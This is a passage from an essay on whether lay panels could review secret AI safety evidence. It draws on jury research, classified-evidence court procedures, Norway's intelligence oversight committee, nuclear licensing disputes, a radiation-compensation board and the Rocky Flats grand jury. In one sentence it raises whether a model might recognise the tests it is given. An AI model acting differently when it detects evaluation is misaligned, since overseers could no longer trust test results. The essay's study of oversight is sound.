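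Jurors who are told how often a method fails do use that information. Brandon Garrett, William Crozier and Rebecca Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, gave 897 people written testimony about either fingerprints or a less familiar method of comparing voices. Participants who learned the error rate for fingerprints were less likely to vote guilty. For voice comparison, which participants already distrusted, the error rate made no clear difference. Telling a panel how often an evaluation misses the behaviour it tests for would probably help most where members began with too much confidence in the evaluation.

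### Which aids help

Deliberation helps people remember evidence. In *Inside the Jury*, Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983) showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of twelve. Individual jurors remembered about 60% of the evidence and less than 30% of the judge's instructions, while the members of a jury together remembered about 90% of the evidence and 80% of the instructions. Groups can therefore correct many individual lapses, provided at least one member remembers the right answer and is willing to speak up. They are less likely to correct a misunderstanding everyone shares.

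The Delaware researchers also tested four aids: taking notes, submitting questions to the experts, a checklist that walked jurors through the DNA evidence, and a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary. The checklist and the notebook improved comprehension modestly. Notes and questions did little by themselves, perhaps because people who don't understand the evidence don't know what to write down or ask. A checklist shows them how the problem is structured before they have to look for gaps in it.

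Heuer and Penrod found similar results in real trials, where they randomly assigned some juries to take notes or ask questions. Jurors who could ask questions felt better informed, but neither practice had much effect on verdicts. The researchers also found little evidence that jurors became advocates or that their questions wasted time, as judges had feared.

These gains are small, and the DNA trial was much shorter and simpler than a developer's internal risk report. Lay members reading such a report could use a checklist to ask, for each test, what result would have worried the company, whether the model might have recognised the test, and who had tried to prove the conclusion wrong. Somebody with expertise would have to write the checklist, and if the developer wrote it, the developer could leave out the questions it least wanted to answer.

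### What does not carry over from juries

Jurors usually decide what happened. Ding had either copied the documents or not, and investigators could trace most of his steps. A panel deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release has to predict how the model will behave with millions of users, in situations nobody has tested. The panel also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, with no equivalent of the three-part definition of a trade secret to guide it.

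Some questions about a model are nevertheless similar to those jurors answer on a verdict form. Members could decide whether the developer ran a test it had promised, whether a result crossed a threshold the developer had set in advance, and whether its public summary matched its internal one. The evidence from juries supports lay judgment on these questions more than on whether the developer's experts are right that an untested danger is unlikely.

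Jurors also hear from two sides, each with a strong interest in exposing the other's weak points. Ding's jurors heard about the mislabelled cartoon only because a defence lawyer had searched the files for mistakes like that. When a developer briefs a panel, there may be nobody in the room with that job. A cleared adviser could do it, but would need enough time and access to find what the developer had left out. Lawyers on both sides also argued about the 105 documents in Ding's case, whereas a panel might receive a short file chosen by the developer or thousands of unsorted transcripts.

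An oversight panel also has no obvious counterpart to the judge. Chhabria restricted expert testimony before the trial, instructed the jurors on the law and overturned part of their verdict. If a panel made a similar mistake in reading a safety case, someone would need access to the evidence to notice it and authority to correct it. If that person worked for the developer or the government, the panel would lose some of its independence.

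Finally, because the prosecution bears the burden of proof in a criminal trial, jurors must acquit if the evidence leaves them unsure. The prosecution therefore has a strong reason to make its evidence understandable. A lay panel needs a similar rule for a safety case that its members cannot follow. If the company may release the model unless the panel objects, a confusing presentation can help the company. If the company needs the panel's approval to release the model, it has to explain the evidence clearly, but the panel could then block a safe model because its members did not understand a good explanation.

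## Whether lay people can be trusted with secrets

Even a panel that understands a safety case could do harm by repeating it to the wrong person. The argument for direct access therefore depends on lay members keeping secret what they learn. Governments protect secrets during lay review in four main ways. American criminal courts replace the secret with a summary, or show it to reviewers and tell them to keep quiet. Norway's parliament vets the people who oversee its intelligence services before they serve. American nuclear regulators admit only named representatives who sign confidentiality undertakings.

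### Summaries in place of secrets

Before 1980, a defendant who knew government secrets could threaten to reveal them at trial and hope that prosecutors would drop the charges. Lawyers called this "greymail". Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets a judge decide before trial which secrets jurors will see and in what form. Robert Timothy Reagan's *Keeping Government Secrets* (2013), a guide for federal judges, explains the process and reprints the Act.

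A former intelligence officer who wants to use a secret report in his defence must first give the judge and the prosecutors written notice with a brief description of the information. If he does not, the judge may exclude the evidence. The government can then ask for a hearing, which is closed if the attorney general certifies that an open one might disclose secrets.

At the hearing, the judge decides whether the jury should hear the evidence. Courts disagree about how much secrecy should count in that decision. One federal appeals court has held that judges may not take classification into account when deciding whether to admit evidence. A trial court opinion on FindLaw follows a different line of cases, in which judges weigh the public interest in secrecy against the defendant's right to prepare a defence.

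If the judge would admit the report, the government may offer a substitute, either a summary or a statement admitting the facts that the report would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would. If it does not, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure, but the judge must then dismiss the indictment or impose a lesser sanction, such as dropping some charges or deciding the disputed issue against the government.

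The American government made one such substitution in the trial of a man who said that Israeli secret police had tortured him into confessing. It admitted that the police were allowed to use hoods, handcuffs and shackles during interrogations, so the jurors did not need to see the classified evidence on that point. The defendant could still question the officers about how they had treated him. The judge drafted an instruction telling jurors that these admissions replaced classified information and that they had to decide how much weight to give them.

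The quality of a substitute depends on how well the judge compares it with the original, and the judge sometimes has to do this without the defence's help. While the two sides are still exchanging documents, the government can ask the judge privately for permission to delete or summarise secret passages. The defence cannot explain how it would have used those passages, because it has not read them. In 2012 a federal appeals court said that its judges had to review such a decision as if they were "standby counsel for the defendants". A lay panel that receives only summaries would similarly need someone to read the originals and consider how each omitted passage might have changed the panel's conclusions.

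### Jurors without clearances

Some jurors see classified documents. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 required the chief justice to write security rules for the courts, and the current version took effect in January 2011. Clerks and court reporters need clearances to handle classified material, but federal judges with life tenure do not.

Paragraph 6 of the rules also exempts jurors. Under it, jurors do not have to undergo a background check or hold a clearance, and the rules may not limit which of the classified exhibits in the case they see. The judge should consider warning jurors not to disclose what they have seen, but the rules do not require jurors to sign anything and set no penalty for disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) confirms that jurors need no clearance.

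The exemption probably has more to do with a criminal defendant's constitutional right to a jury than with any evidence that jurors are discreet. In a 1977 civil case, where that right does not apply, a federal appeals court ruled a jury trial inappropriate because of the large amount of classified material. Jurors in criminal cases also see only a small part of the government's files, after the judge and both sides have argued over the evidence, and security officers control the documents in the courtroom.

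Courts have several ways to share secret evidence with jurors but not spectators. In a 1986 espionage trial, the judge let the lawyers play secret recordings through headphones. Under the "silent witness rule", the judge, jurors, lawyers and witness each have a copy of a document, and the witness discusses it in code. The witness might call a country "A" and a person "X", so that spectators cannot tell what the testimony is about.

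Testimony in code may be hard for jurors to follow and for lawyers to test. In 2007 prosecutors wanted to make extensive use of the silent witness rule, which allows such testimony, against Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman. The two former officials of a pro-Israel lobbying group were accused of receiving and passing on classified information. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Judge T.S. Ellis rejected the plan because it would make effective cross-examination "virtually impossible". He later set four conditions for using the rule. The government must show an overriding reason for secrecy, restrict the public's view no more than necessary, and show that there is no reasonable alternative. The defendant must also be able to mount substantially the same defence as with full public disclosure.

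A federal appeals court first approved a use of the rule in *US v. Kevin Mallory* (2022). Judge Niemeyer's opinion upheld the former CIA officer's conviction for conspiring to pass defence information to Chinese agents. The public could attend the whole trial but could not see certain exhibits, according to The Federal Docket's *United States v. Mallory* (2022). Mallory had objected that he could not introduce public material from which spectators might have worked out the secret. Lawfare warns that the decision does not approve every use of the rule.

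### Norway's vetted overseers

Norway gives lay people much wider access but checks them first. The Storting, its parliament, elects seven people to the EOS Committee, which oversees the country's intelligence, surveillance and security services. According to the committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026), five members have political backgrounds in different parties and the other two have legal and technological expertise, so most members are lay people. Serving members of parliament and anyone who has worked for the services cannot join. Members serve for up to eight years, and the post takes about a fifth of a full-time job, or slightly less than a third for the chair.

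All members and staff need clearance for Top Secret information and its NATO equivalent. Parliament's administration decides who receives clearance, and parliament's presiding officers hear appeals, so the services they oversee have no formal power to keep out an awkward overseer by refusing a clearance.

Once cleared, members can demand access to the services' archives, registers and premises. They can search the services' computer systems directly without the services learning what they searched for. The committee's decisions about what to examine are binding, though a service may record a protest, which the committee must publish with its annual report. In 2025 the committee carried out 18 inspections and opened 26 cases on its own initiative. However, it cannot demand ministries' internal documents, give the services orders or seek more classified information than its task requires. In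 a crisis or war, a ministry can suspend the committee's work until parliament decides otherwise.

The members have a permanent secretariat with its own technology department, and they can hire outside experts as long as the services do not employ them. In 2025 the committee spent about 52 million kroner. It also reported that the Norwegian Intelligence Service had unlawfully stored the content of communications collected from cross-border fibre-optic cables. *The EOS Committee’s special report on unlawful data storage* (Færaas, 2026) links to the published findings. The law treats content differently from metadata, such as a message's sender and time, but the service had bought software that did not suit its needs. Former politicians would probably have struggled to find a fault like this without technical help.

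Under the Norwegian law, a member who breaks the duty of secrecy, whether deliberately or through gross negligence, faces a fine or up to a year in prison, or more if a stricter law applies. The same penalty covers officials who refuse to hand over documents or give evidence to the overseers.

The committee's annual reports must be unclassified. Before publication, the committee sends each service the passages about that service so that officials can check them for classified information and factual errors. If the committee and a service disagree about whether something is secret, the government's decision is binding. The committee decides how much of its unclassified material to publish. It may tell people who complain about surveillance only whether their complaint gave valid grounds for criticism, because even the fact that they were not under surveillance is classified.

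The government used its power over classification in the case of Frode Berg, a Norwegian whom Russia had imprisoned for spying. News in English reported that the defence minister kept the committee's report classified, citing cooperation with foreign intelligence services. The committee disagreed but could not publish the report.

### Citizen groups in nuclear licensing

People who object to a nuclear plant's licence can challenge it before a licensing board of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some of the evidence may be "safeguards information", meaning unclassified details of a plant's security that the law keeps from the public. A group that wants to see this information must show a need to know, and a protective order limits who may read it and how they store it.

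In 2003 the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, a citizen group, challenged Duke Energy's plan to test a new fuel at its Catawba plant in South Carolina. The fuel mixed uranium with plutonium and was part of a joint American and Russian programme to dispose of plutonium from weapons. Until Duke loaded the four test assemblies into the reactor, their plutonium would bring the plant under strict rules meant for facilities that process nuclear material. Duke asked for exemptions from some of these rules, arguing that the assemblies, each more than 12 feet long and about 1,500 pounds, were much harder to steal and use than the material at those facilities. According to the NRC, getting enough material for a bomb would take a large quantity of the fuel and an elaborate extraction process.

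In December 2003 the board issued a protective order that let the group's lawyer, Diane Curran, and its expert, the physicist Edwin Lyman, read the unpublished part of Duke's application after both had signed non-disclosure affidavits. That part described the extra security measures Duke planned and the ones it thought unnecessary. The group's other members could not read it, so Curran and Lyman acted much like cleared advisers.

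Most of the later disputes were about further documents. In January 2004 the board gave the group access to some of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s own protected information, but the commissioners reversed this in February. They held in *Memorandum and Order* (2004) that the group had not shown the information was indispensable to framing its objections. The board and the parties then argued about what "indispensable" meant. By August, Duke was claiming that the test was stricter than the ordinary rule for exchanging evidence before a hearing, according to an NRC order.

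In September the board allowed the group to see two classified documents containing security guidance, and in October the commissioners reversed that decision too. They reasoned that the guidance applied to large fuel-processing plants, whereas Catawba was a reactor that would hold four assemblies for a short time, and their decision did not depend on whether Curran and Lyman could keep a secret.

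The group replied that the commissioners had used their own view of the case to deny it the evidence it needed to challenge that view. The dispute over Duke's exemptions was partly about how attractive the fuel would be to thieves. In December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied prejudging anything, saying the board would still decide whether Duke's security measures were adequate. The commissioners may well have been right that the documents were irrelevant, but the group could not check. Any need-to-know rule creates the same problem when the people applying it have already formed an opinion on the issue.

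The restrictions also covered Curran's office. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff inspected it and found it secure enough for the documents she already had, but they objected to her storing more sensitive ones there, including diagrams of the plant's security. The board heard the argument and allowed the storage the same day, according to a filing published by the NRC. SecurityInfoWatch's *Fight over Duke Energy Fuel Test Pits Security, Disclosure* reported that Louis Zeller, an official of the group, complained to a reporter that it had been dealing with "the law firm of Block, Stall and Fudgeit" (his name for the NRC's lawyers).

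Nuclear regulators still use protective orders, sometimes with less conflict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) gives an environmental group access to sensitive information about the planned Long Mott plant, on terms the group and the applicant jointly proposed. An earlier order in the case required each additional reader to sign a non-disclosure agreement before seeing the information. This information is less sensitive than safeguards information, which may be one reason the two sides could agree.

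### What is known about leaks

No published figures appear to compare how often lay people and professionals leak the secrets they hold. The best-known leaks came from professionals. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a vast number of secret files in 2013. Kevin Mallory had served in the CIA, and Linwei Ding was an engineer at Google. A Defense Department analyst pleaded guilty to giving secrets to Rosen and Weissman, two lobbyists without clearances. Prosecutors dropped the case against the lobbyists in 2009, before trial.

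The Norwegian broadcaster NRK used documents leaked by Snowden to report that the Norwegian Intelligence Service had for years collected and stored information on Norwegians' communications. According to News in English, the lawyer Jon Wessel-Aas complained that the public had previously received only "cryptic hints" from the EOS Committee's 2016 report. The vetted overseers had published no details, and an insider in another country leaked them. The committee's restraint may show that its members were discreet, but the rules on classified information would have stopped it from publishing the details anyway.

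These examples cannot show that lay people are safer. Several million Americans hold security clearances, while only a few lay people have ever reviewed comparable secrets, so professionals would account for most leaks even if lay people were individually much more careless. Investigators also look harder for leaks by officials, and might never hear about a juror who described a secret exhibit to her husband.

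The available records do not settle whether lay people can be trusted with secrets. Reagan's guide explains court procedures and does not count breaches. Court security officers must report any actual, attempted or potential violation to the judge and the Department of Justice, so the government may have a record, but those reports are not normally public. The Norwegian law does not include breaches by the EOS Committee's own members in its list of what the committee's annual report should contain. The Catawba orders discuss where Curran could keep her documents, but they settled disputes about access and would not necessarily mention a leak.

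Even if no member of Norway's EOS Committee had leaked anything in thirty years, that record could not rule out a leak rate that would worry a developer with a very sensitive secret. Seven members serving for thirty years make 210 years of service. If each member had a 1.4% chance of leaking in any given year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no leaks in that time. The 1.4% rate is fourteen times the one-in-a-thousand rate used earlier to illustrate the risk of adding readers.

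The damage from a leak also depends on how much the person could take. Snowden and Ding had access to large collections of files and could copy them. Jurors see a few exhibits under supervision, and Curran kept selected documents in an office that inspectors had visited. A lay member who read files only in a guarded room, without a phone, could reveal the main point of a secret but would find it hard to reproduce technical details. These restrictions would protect a long list of software vulnerabilities quite well but would do little for a secret that fits in one sentence, such as the existence of an unreleased model.

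### What each method costs

| Method | Check on the reader | Duty on the reader | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary instead of the secret | None | No special duty | Readers cannot tell what the summary left out |
| Direct sight by jurors | Ordinary jury selection | The judge's instruction | The public cannot follow part of the trial |
| Vetted overseers | Top Secret clearance | Secrecy, with up to a year in prison for a breach | Vetting excludes some people and takes time |
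| Admitted representatives | Need to know, as regulators judge it | Signed affidavit and protective order | Other members of the group see nothing |

All four methods take time, including those that do not involve vetting. In *United States v. Rosen*, a sealed hearing on proposed substitutes and the silent witness rule took eleven days between July and September (Ellis 2007). The government can also appeal against an order to disclose classified information, and the trial has to wait for the result. At Catawba, disputes over need to know lasted through most of 2004, and the citizen group could not file its security objections until the commissioners had settled the first of these disputes.

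Clearances can take even longer, as members of the radiation workers' board found. Norway's EOS Committee found long waits across the country's clearance system, which put people's careers on hold and could harm national security. In December 2025 the government announced that it intended to create a single authority for civilian and military clearances. A panel that had to review an AI model before its release would need to recruit and clear its members months in advance, because a company is unlikely to wait for background checks.

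Vetting also changes who can serve. In 2024 the EOS Committee criticised the Norwegian armed forces' security department for slow progress in vetting conscripts with connections to other countries, and two years later it saw few signs of improvement. A lay panel could easily lose people with such connections, either because officials rejected them or because their checks were unfinished when the panel began work.

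Security vetting could greatly change the makeup of a randomly chosen panel. Suppose a tenth of the public has close relatives abroad, and officials reject half of them but only one in twenty other people. The share of panel members with relatives abroad would fall from 10% to about 5.5%. These rates are invented, and actual ones would depend on the country and the level of clearance. But the panel would underrepresent a group whose views might differ from the majority's, for instance on whether a government should use AI to monitor foreigners. The United States generally limits clearances to citizens, which would exclude other residents from the panel.

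An organiser could replace each rejected person with someone of similar age, education and political views, the characteristics that the Swiss assembly's weighted lottery balanced in its initial selection. This would restore the balance on those characteristics, but the body would still lack people who had been turned away by security officials, an experience that might affect how someone judges a secretive institution. Norway leaves the decision on whom to reject to parliament's administration, which prevents the overseen services from choosing their overseers but does not remove this bias.

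Penalties may discourage people from volunteering. In Norway a member can go to prison for gross negligence, which could include carelessness with a document. Former politicians with a paid post and professional staff may accept that risk more readily than a shop worker chosen by lottery. Only about a quarter of the people who answered the Swiss organisers' survey were willing to attend, even though no secrets were involved. The threat of prosecution would probably have reduced that share, and might have put off cautious people in particular, who may be the most likely to keep a secret.

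American courts avoid the problem because jury service is compulsory. In the nuclear cases, the legal risk falls on a lawyer and an expert who accept such duties as part of their work. If only deliberate disclosure were punished, fewer people might be deterred from serving on a lottery panel, but the panel would have less protection against careless members. Keeping the documents in a guarded room would prevent some careless disclosures, but members would have to travel to read them.

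## Whether a body sworn to secrecy can answer to the public

When lay members keep the secrets they are shown, the public has only their word for what the secret material shows. Sagar argues that outsiders have no good reason to trust overseers whose work they cannot see. Three American bodies that reviewed the nuclear weapons programme faced this problem. Many members of the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health could not read some of the records behind the decisions they were reviewing. Grand jurors who investigated the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado saw a great deal of evidence, but a judge refused to publish their report. A presidential committee on human radiation experiments persuaded agencies to release some of the most important secret documents it relied on.

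### Estimating a dose or compensating a class

Congress created the compensation programme for nuclear weapons workers in 2000. When a former worker with cancer applies, NIOSH normally estimates how much radiation the affected organ received at work. The Department of Labor then calculates the probability that this radiation caused the cancer, resolving most of the uncertainty in the worker's favour. If the probability is 50 per cent or more, the worker receives $150,000 and medical care.

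At the Oak Ridge meeting in January 2006, NIOSH scientist Jim Neton explained how his colleagues make these estimates (NIOSH transcript, *Thirty-Fifth Meeting, Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health*, 2006). They look first for measurements of the individual, such as badge readings and laboratory tests for radioactive material in the body. If those are missing, they use workplace measurements, such as air samples. If those are missing too, they try to calculate the dose from the type and amount of radioactive material people handled.

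When the records are too poor for any of these methods, the government can add a class of workers to the Special Exposure Cohort. Members qualify for compensation if they have one of 22 listed cancers and, in most cases, worked at least 250 days. For a class to be added, NIOSH must find that it cannot estimate the doses accurately enough and that the radiation probably endangered the workers' health. An estimate is accurate enough if officials can set a maximum dose for every type of cancer under plausible conditions. They may not set that maximum by multiplying a doubtful figure until it is certain to be too high.

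The petition from the Pacific Proving Grounds, where the United States set off just over 100 nuclear detonations between 1946 and 1962, shows how this test works. Most of the workers had worn badges that measured radiation from outside the body, but NIOSH found almost no measurements of radioactive material they had inhaled or swallowed. The Defense Department had a computer model that inferred those internal doses from badge readings, but a National Research Council review had questioned its upper limits in 2003. NIOSH proposed a class, but the board wanted more information before it voted. It asked that at least one of its members be present when NIOSH discussed the missing doses with Defense Department staff.

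Under its charter, the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health advises the health secretary on the scientific quality of the dose estimates and on whether there is a class of workers whose doses nobody can feasibly estimate. Secrecy complicates both tasks, because NIOSH might produce an accurate estimate from classified records that neither the worker nor most of the board can read. The law does not make clear whether an estimate is "feasible" if the people it affects can never check it.

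### The Iowa petition

The board faced this question over the Iowa Army Ammunition Plant near Burlington, where workers in a section called Line 1 had assembled nuclear weapons. *Dose reconstruction for occupational ionizing radiation exposure among atomic weapons workers* (Fuortes, Mikulski and Field, 2005) reports that the plant had one of the highest rates of compensation claims per head of any site in the weapons complex. The government had sent 605 Iowa cases to NIOSH for dose estimates. The paper describes the assessment of exposure in the plant's early years as "rudimentary and sporadic".

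In October 2004 NIOSH accepted a petition for evaluation on behalf of nearly everyone who had worked on Line 1 between 1947 and 1974. The evaluation report, published by CDC, lists technicians, production staff, engineers, inspectors, guards and maintenance workers. NIOSH later merged three similar petitions into this petition.

NIOSH had already published a site profile for the plant in April 2004. A site profile describes a site's history and the assumptions officials use to estimate doses there, so a mistake in it can affect hundreds of claims. Former workers criticised the Iowa profile at meetings that June and July, and NIOSH staff worked on these criticisms from August to October. The staff then met with the Department of Energy in a secure setting and used classified records to write a document that they hoped the department would judge to be unclassified.

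In the official notice of the board's February 2005 meeting in St. Louis, NIOSH warned that it could not expect to have the records it needed to evaluate part of the petition publicly "on a transparent and timely basis", and asked for the board's guidance. On 9 February the board voted to recommend adding the Iowa workers to the cohort for the period when radioactive material was at the plant.

Paul Ziemer, the board's chair, said at a telephone meeting in April that one of the main reasons for that vote was transparency, meaning whether NIOSH could make public the information behind its dose estimates, according to the transcript, NIOSH's *Twenty-Ninth Meeting, Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health* (2005). The board had therefore recommended compensation largely because the evidence was secret. Ziemer added that it had not fully examined the quality of the data, because the transparency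 issue had seemed overriding.

The secrecy lasted only five more days. On 14 February the Department of Energy told NIOSH that the revised site profile was unclassified, and redacted nothing. NIOSH spent a month preparing and checking an electronic version, and approved the document on 14 March. By then Ziemer was ready to send the board's recommendation to the health secretary, but he held it back and wrote to the members on 16 March to explain why.

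Ziemer was worried about a legal deadline. Once the board recommended adding a class, the secretary had 30 days to send a decision to Congress, and would have had to compare the board's recommendation with one from NIOSH based on different information. Ziemer wanted members to read the new document first, especially the material on the years after 1962, which the department had just cleared for release.

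Some members thought he had handled this badly. Michael Gibson, the president of a union local in Ohio, complained that NIOSH had left the board "in the dark" and that its members had learned of the delay from copies of letters from members of Congress. Larry Elliott of NIOSH replied that he had told the February meeting about the revised profile. Henry Anderson, who had joined that meeting by telephone, said he might have missed it. Nobody could have known in February how or when the classification review would end.

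The dispute was partly about who the board answered to. Gibson wanted members to decide for themselves whether new information justified holding back their recommendation. Bob Anderson, listening with the Iowa plant group, urged them at least to vote on the delay to avoid becoming a "neutered board". The members voted to wait until the next meeting, with Gibson and Melius abstaining.

### Reading the Iowa records

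Lewis Wade, the board's executive secretary, had meanwhile asked the board's technical contractor, SC&A, to review the revised profile. He acted on his own authority because there was no time to convene the board, and he promised to find extra money for the review. He also arranged for two SC&A staff to get Q clearances in less than four weeks, far faster than NIOSH's own staff usually got theirs. He did not say whether the two had held clearances before.

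SC&A sent NIOSH about 65 questions and issues in two memos. The two sides and some board members held a three-hour conference call in early April, and NIOSH promised a public transcript. They could discuss only about half of the questions because the rest touched on classified matters. SC&A also split its staff into two groups, one using classified records to study the period before 1962 and the other using unclassified records to study the later years.

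On 12 April two SC&A staff and two board members were due to spend a day reading classified documents in Germantown, Maryland, where the Department of Energy has offices. Mark Griffon, one of the members, warned his colleagues that officials would have to declassify any notes he took, and that he could not discuss the records outside secure areas. He thought rushing the decision would be "another mistake". Robert Presley, who also seems to have made the trip, was more optimistic and told the board that once he and the others had seen everything, they could "report to the Board that everything is all right".

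If Presley had made that report, his colleagues would have had trouble evaluating it. They could have asked him how long he had spent with the records and whether anyone had refused him a document, but not what the records contained. Neither reader was a typical lay member. Griffon ran a company called Creative Pollution Solutions, and Presley was an engineer at a nuclear weapons plant. Gibson, who had spoken up most for the workers, would have had to rely on Griffon and Presley.

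Gibson also asked the board to apologise to the Iowa workers for raising their hopes. Wanda Munn, a retired nuclear engineer, said she would accept a note of explanation, but added that the board had acted in good faith on the information it had. Gibson agreed that the board had done nothing improper and blamed the agencies that were supposed to keep it informed.

### Why the Iowa workers won

SC&A delivered two partial reports on 18 and 22 April, according to its *Draft Review of NIOSH Site Profile for the Atomic Energy Operations* (2005). On 25 April Tom Vilsack, Iowa's governor, urged the board to support the workers, and the board took up the petition again in Cedar Rapids the next day. On 20 May the health secretary added to the cohort everyone who had worked on Line 1 for at least 250 days between March 1949 and 1974, according to the Federal Register's *Final Effect of Designation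 of a Class of Employees* (2005). The decision took effect on 19 June.

NIOSH's *Iowa Ordnance Plant* shows that the same petition also led to a smaller class of radiographers, who had worked with radiation in support of Line 1 in 1948 and early 1949. NIOSH did not add anyone for 1946 to April 1948 because the plant had not yet begun using radioactive materials.

Transparency clearly drove the February vote, but it cannot be the whole reason for the final decision, because the class includes the years after 1962, when the department had already cleared the information for publication. In its list of revisions to the site profile, NIOSH attributes its December 2005 changes to a "feasibility determination" by the secretary. Such a determination is the ordinary legal ground for adding a class and concerns how well officials can estimate doses. The revised profile was 19 pages long, down from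 79 in March, presumably because NIOSH no longer needed most of its methods for estimating doses on Line 1.

The delay frustrated the workers, but it may also have helped them. A decision based on secrecy alone would have been open to the legal objection the government raised a few months later. By May the board and its contractor had examined the data, and the secretary could base the decision on the data's weakness instead.

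### Whether secrecy alone can qualify a class

At Oak Ridge in January 2006, Wade reported the health department's position that secrecy alone could not qualify a class if officials could estimate the doses accurately from classified records. Under that rule, the main reason for the board's first Iowa vote would not have counted.

The position rested on advice from the Justice Department. Wade said he had asked about this twice, and that the department's lawyers had given their opinion only orally. The board had already sent a letter requesting a written opinion and had received no answer. Gibson asked why the lawyers would not write it down. Wade could not tell him, but offered to ask again. The board therefore could not read the classified records or the legal reasoning behind the claim that it did not need to see them.

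The government's interpretation is easy to defend because the test written into the law is whether officials can estimate doses, not whether they can publish their evidence. It also avoids odd results, such as having to compensate a class whose doses the government knew to be tiny because the records that proved it were classified. But an estimate is only known to be accurate after somebody has checked it. The board was created partly to check NIOSH's estimates, and its review matters most when outsiders cannot do their own.

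This was the core of Melius's objection to the policy, which he said "essentially disenfranchises us". He thought it would also damage whatever credibility the board added to NIOSH's recommendations. He asked whether the board was supposed to let such petitions pass through, or write a letter "saying sorry, we can't do anything".

Wade answered that members with Q clearances would read the records and report to the rest "in summary". Melius agreed that more clearances would help, but noted that members with a conflict of interest at a site could not review petitions from it. He doubted whether any cleared member could review classified records about Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge where Presley, for instance, worked. People who already have clearances often got them by working in the weapons complex, so the rules that keep a review independent can exclude the members who are able to read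 the records.

Ziemer added that the board had already had trouble getting members cleared, and that it would be too late to start once a petition had arrived. Clearance takes nine months to a year by Elliott's figure, but the secretary has only 30 days to act once the board recommends a class.

Elliott also pointed out that NIOSH had finished 12,000 individual dose estimates without using classified information in any of them. He thought the policy might affect some petitions and perhaps "a claim or two in the future". If he was right, the dispute was about rare cases, and the board could do nearly all of its work in public.

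However, his figure probably understates how much classified records can influence the estimates. NIOSH staff had used such records to revise the Iowa site profile, although the finished document was unclassified. An official who applied that profile to a worker's claim would presumably have counted the estimate as using no classified information. The worker could read the whole profile but could not check some of the evidence behind its assumptions.

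The discussion ended without a decision. Gibson moved to tell Congress that the policy might prevent the board from doing its job, but nobody seconded the motion. Melius preferred to write to the health secretary and ask again for the Justice Department's opinion. Ziemer asked the two of them to draft a motion for the next day. It is unclear whether the Justice Department ever produced the written opinion.

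Classified work still complicates petitions, including one concerning the Pinellas Plant in Florida, a former weapons plant whose workers handled tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and made small generators powered by the heat of radioactive material. According to EECAP's *Pinellas ABRWH Transcript Digest 2016 2026* (2026), a working group of the board had questioned whether the fuel for those generators arrived already sealed, and relied heavily on assumptions about how well it was contained. The digest lists classified operations among the main unresolved issues as of January 2026. The board was due to meet in Tampa on 26 and 27 August 2026. For that meeting, DeGarmo prepared a briefing book on the petition, *Evaluating the Reliability of Occupational Dose Reconstruction at the Pinellas Plant* (2026).

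EECAP's digest is not an official record. An unresolved issue about classified operations could mean that members have not been able to read the records, that they have read them and cannot say what they found, or that NIOSH has not finished its own work on them. The Pinellas petition is therefore good evidence that secrecy still hinders the board twenty years after Oak Ridge, but weaker evidence that anyone has reopened the argument about whether secrecy alone can qualify a class.

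### The Rocky Flats grand jury

On the day the government published its final notice about the Iowa class, it also announced that NIOSH would evaluate a petition from union members at Rocky Flats, a plant northwest of Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Another body of lay people had spent years examining secret evidence about the plant. In June 1989 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it, looking for evidence that the Department of Energy and its contractor, Rockwell International, had illegally stored, burned and dumped hazardous waste.

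A federal court swore in a special grand jury that August. Congress created special grand juries in 1970, mainly to fight organised crime. They can sit for up to three years and, unlike ordinary grand juries, may ask a judge to publish a report on certain kinds of official misconduct. The jurors were ordinary residents of Colorado, and their foreman, Wes McKinley, was a rancher. Over about two and a half years they heard roughly a hundred witnesses and had access to hundreds of boxes of documents.

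They had much better access than the radiation board's uncleared members. They saw original evidence, questioned witnesses and had time to learn the subject. By early 1992 many of them wanted to charge individual employees of Rockwell and the Department of Energy. But a federal indictment also needs a prosecutor's signature, and the prosecutors had been negotiating with Rockwell. In March 1992 the company agreed to plead guilty to ten environmental crimes and pay $18.5 million, and the prosecutors charged no individuals.

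Michael Norton, the US attorney in Denver, publicly defended the agreement. He argued that the evidence would not support charges against individuals, and that the most dramatic early allegation, that Rockwell had secretly burned waste at night, had not held up. The jurors thought the people responsible were escaping punishment. They wrote their own report accusing the department and its contractors of breaking the law at the plant for years, and asked the court to release it.

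Judge Sherman Finesilver refused to release the grand jury's report in September 1992, concluding that it went beyond what the law allowed special grand juries to publish. His concern was reasonable, because a published report can accuse people who have not been charged and so will never have a trial in which to answer. But his decision left the public with only one side of a disagreement, because Norton could explain why he had accepted the plea, while jurors who described the evidence that had led them to a different view risked punishment for contempt of court.

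The report leaked within days. *Westword*, a Denver weekly, published much of it, and an investigation of the leak followed. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. In January 1993 the judge released a version with some passages removed, along with the Justice Department's response. A congressional subcommittee had meanwhile examined the plea agreement and criticised the prosecutors, using testimony and documents it had obtained itself.

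If a juror was the source of the leak, this case is awkward for the argument that lay people can keep secrets, because a lay member broke a legal duty of silence in one of the best-known reviews by lay people. But the leak concerned a conclusion that the jurors had tried to publish lawfully, not weapons designs or anything else that would have helped an enemy. Reviewers may feel much more justified in disclosing serious wrongdoing without approval when they have no approved way to report it.

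Several jurors spent years looking for a lawful way to speak. In November 1992 a group of them asked President-elect Bill Clinton to appoint a special prosecutor. In 1996 some of them asked the federal court in Denver to release them from secrecy so they could describe what they saw as misconduct by the prosecutors. The court eventually dismissed the request. In 2006 a federal appeals court sent part of the case back for the judge to consider whether courts have inherent power to release grand jurors from the secrecy rule, the unsettled question that McKnight examines. The jurors are not known to have won a general release.

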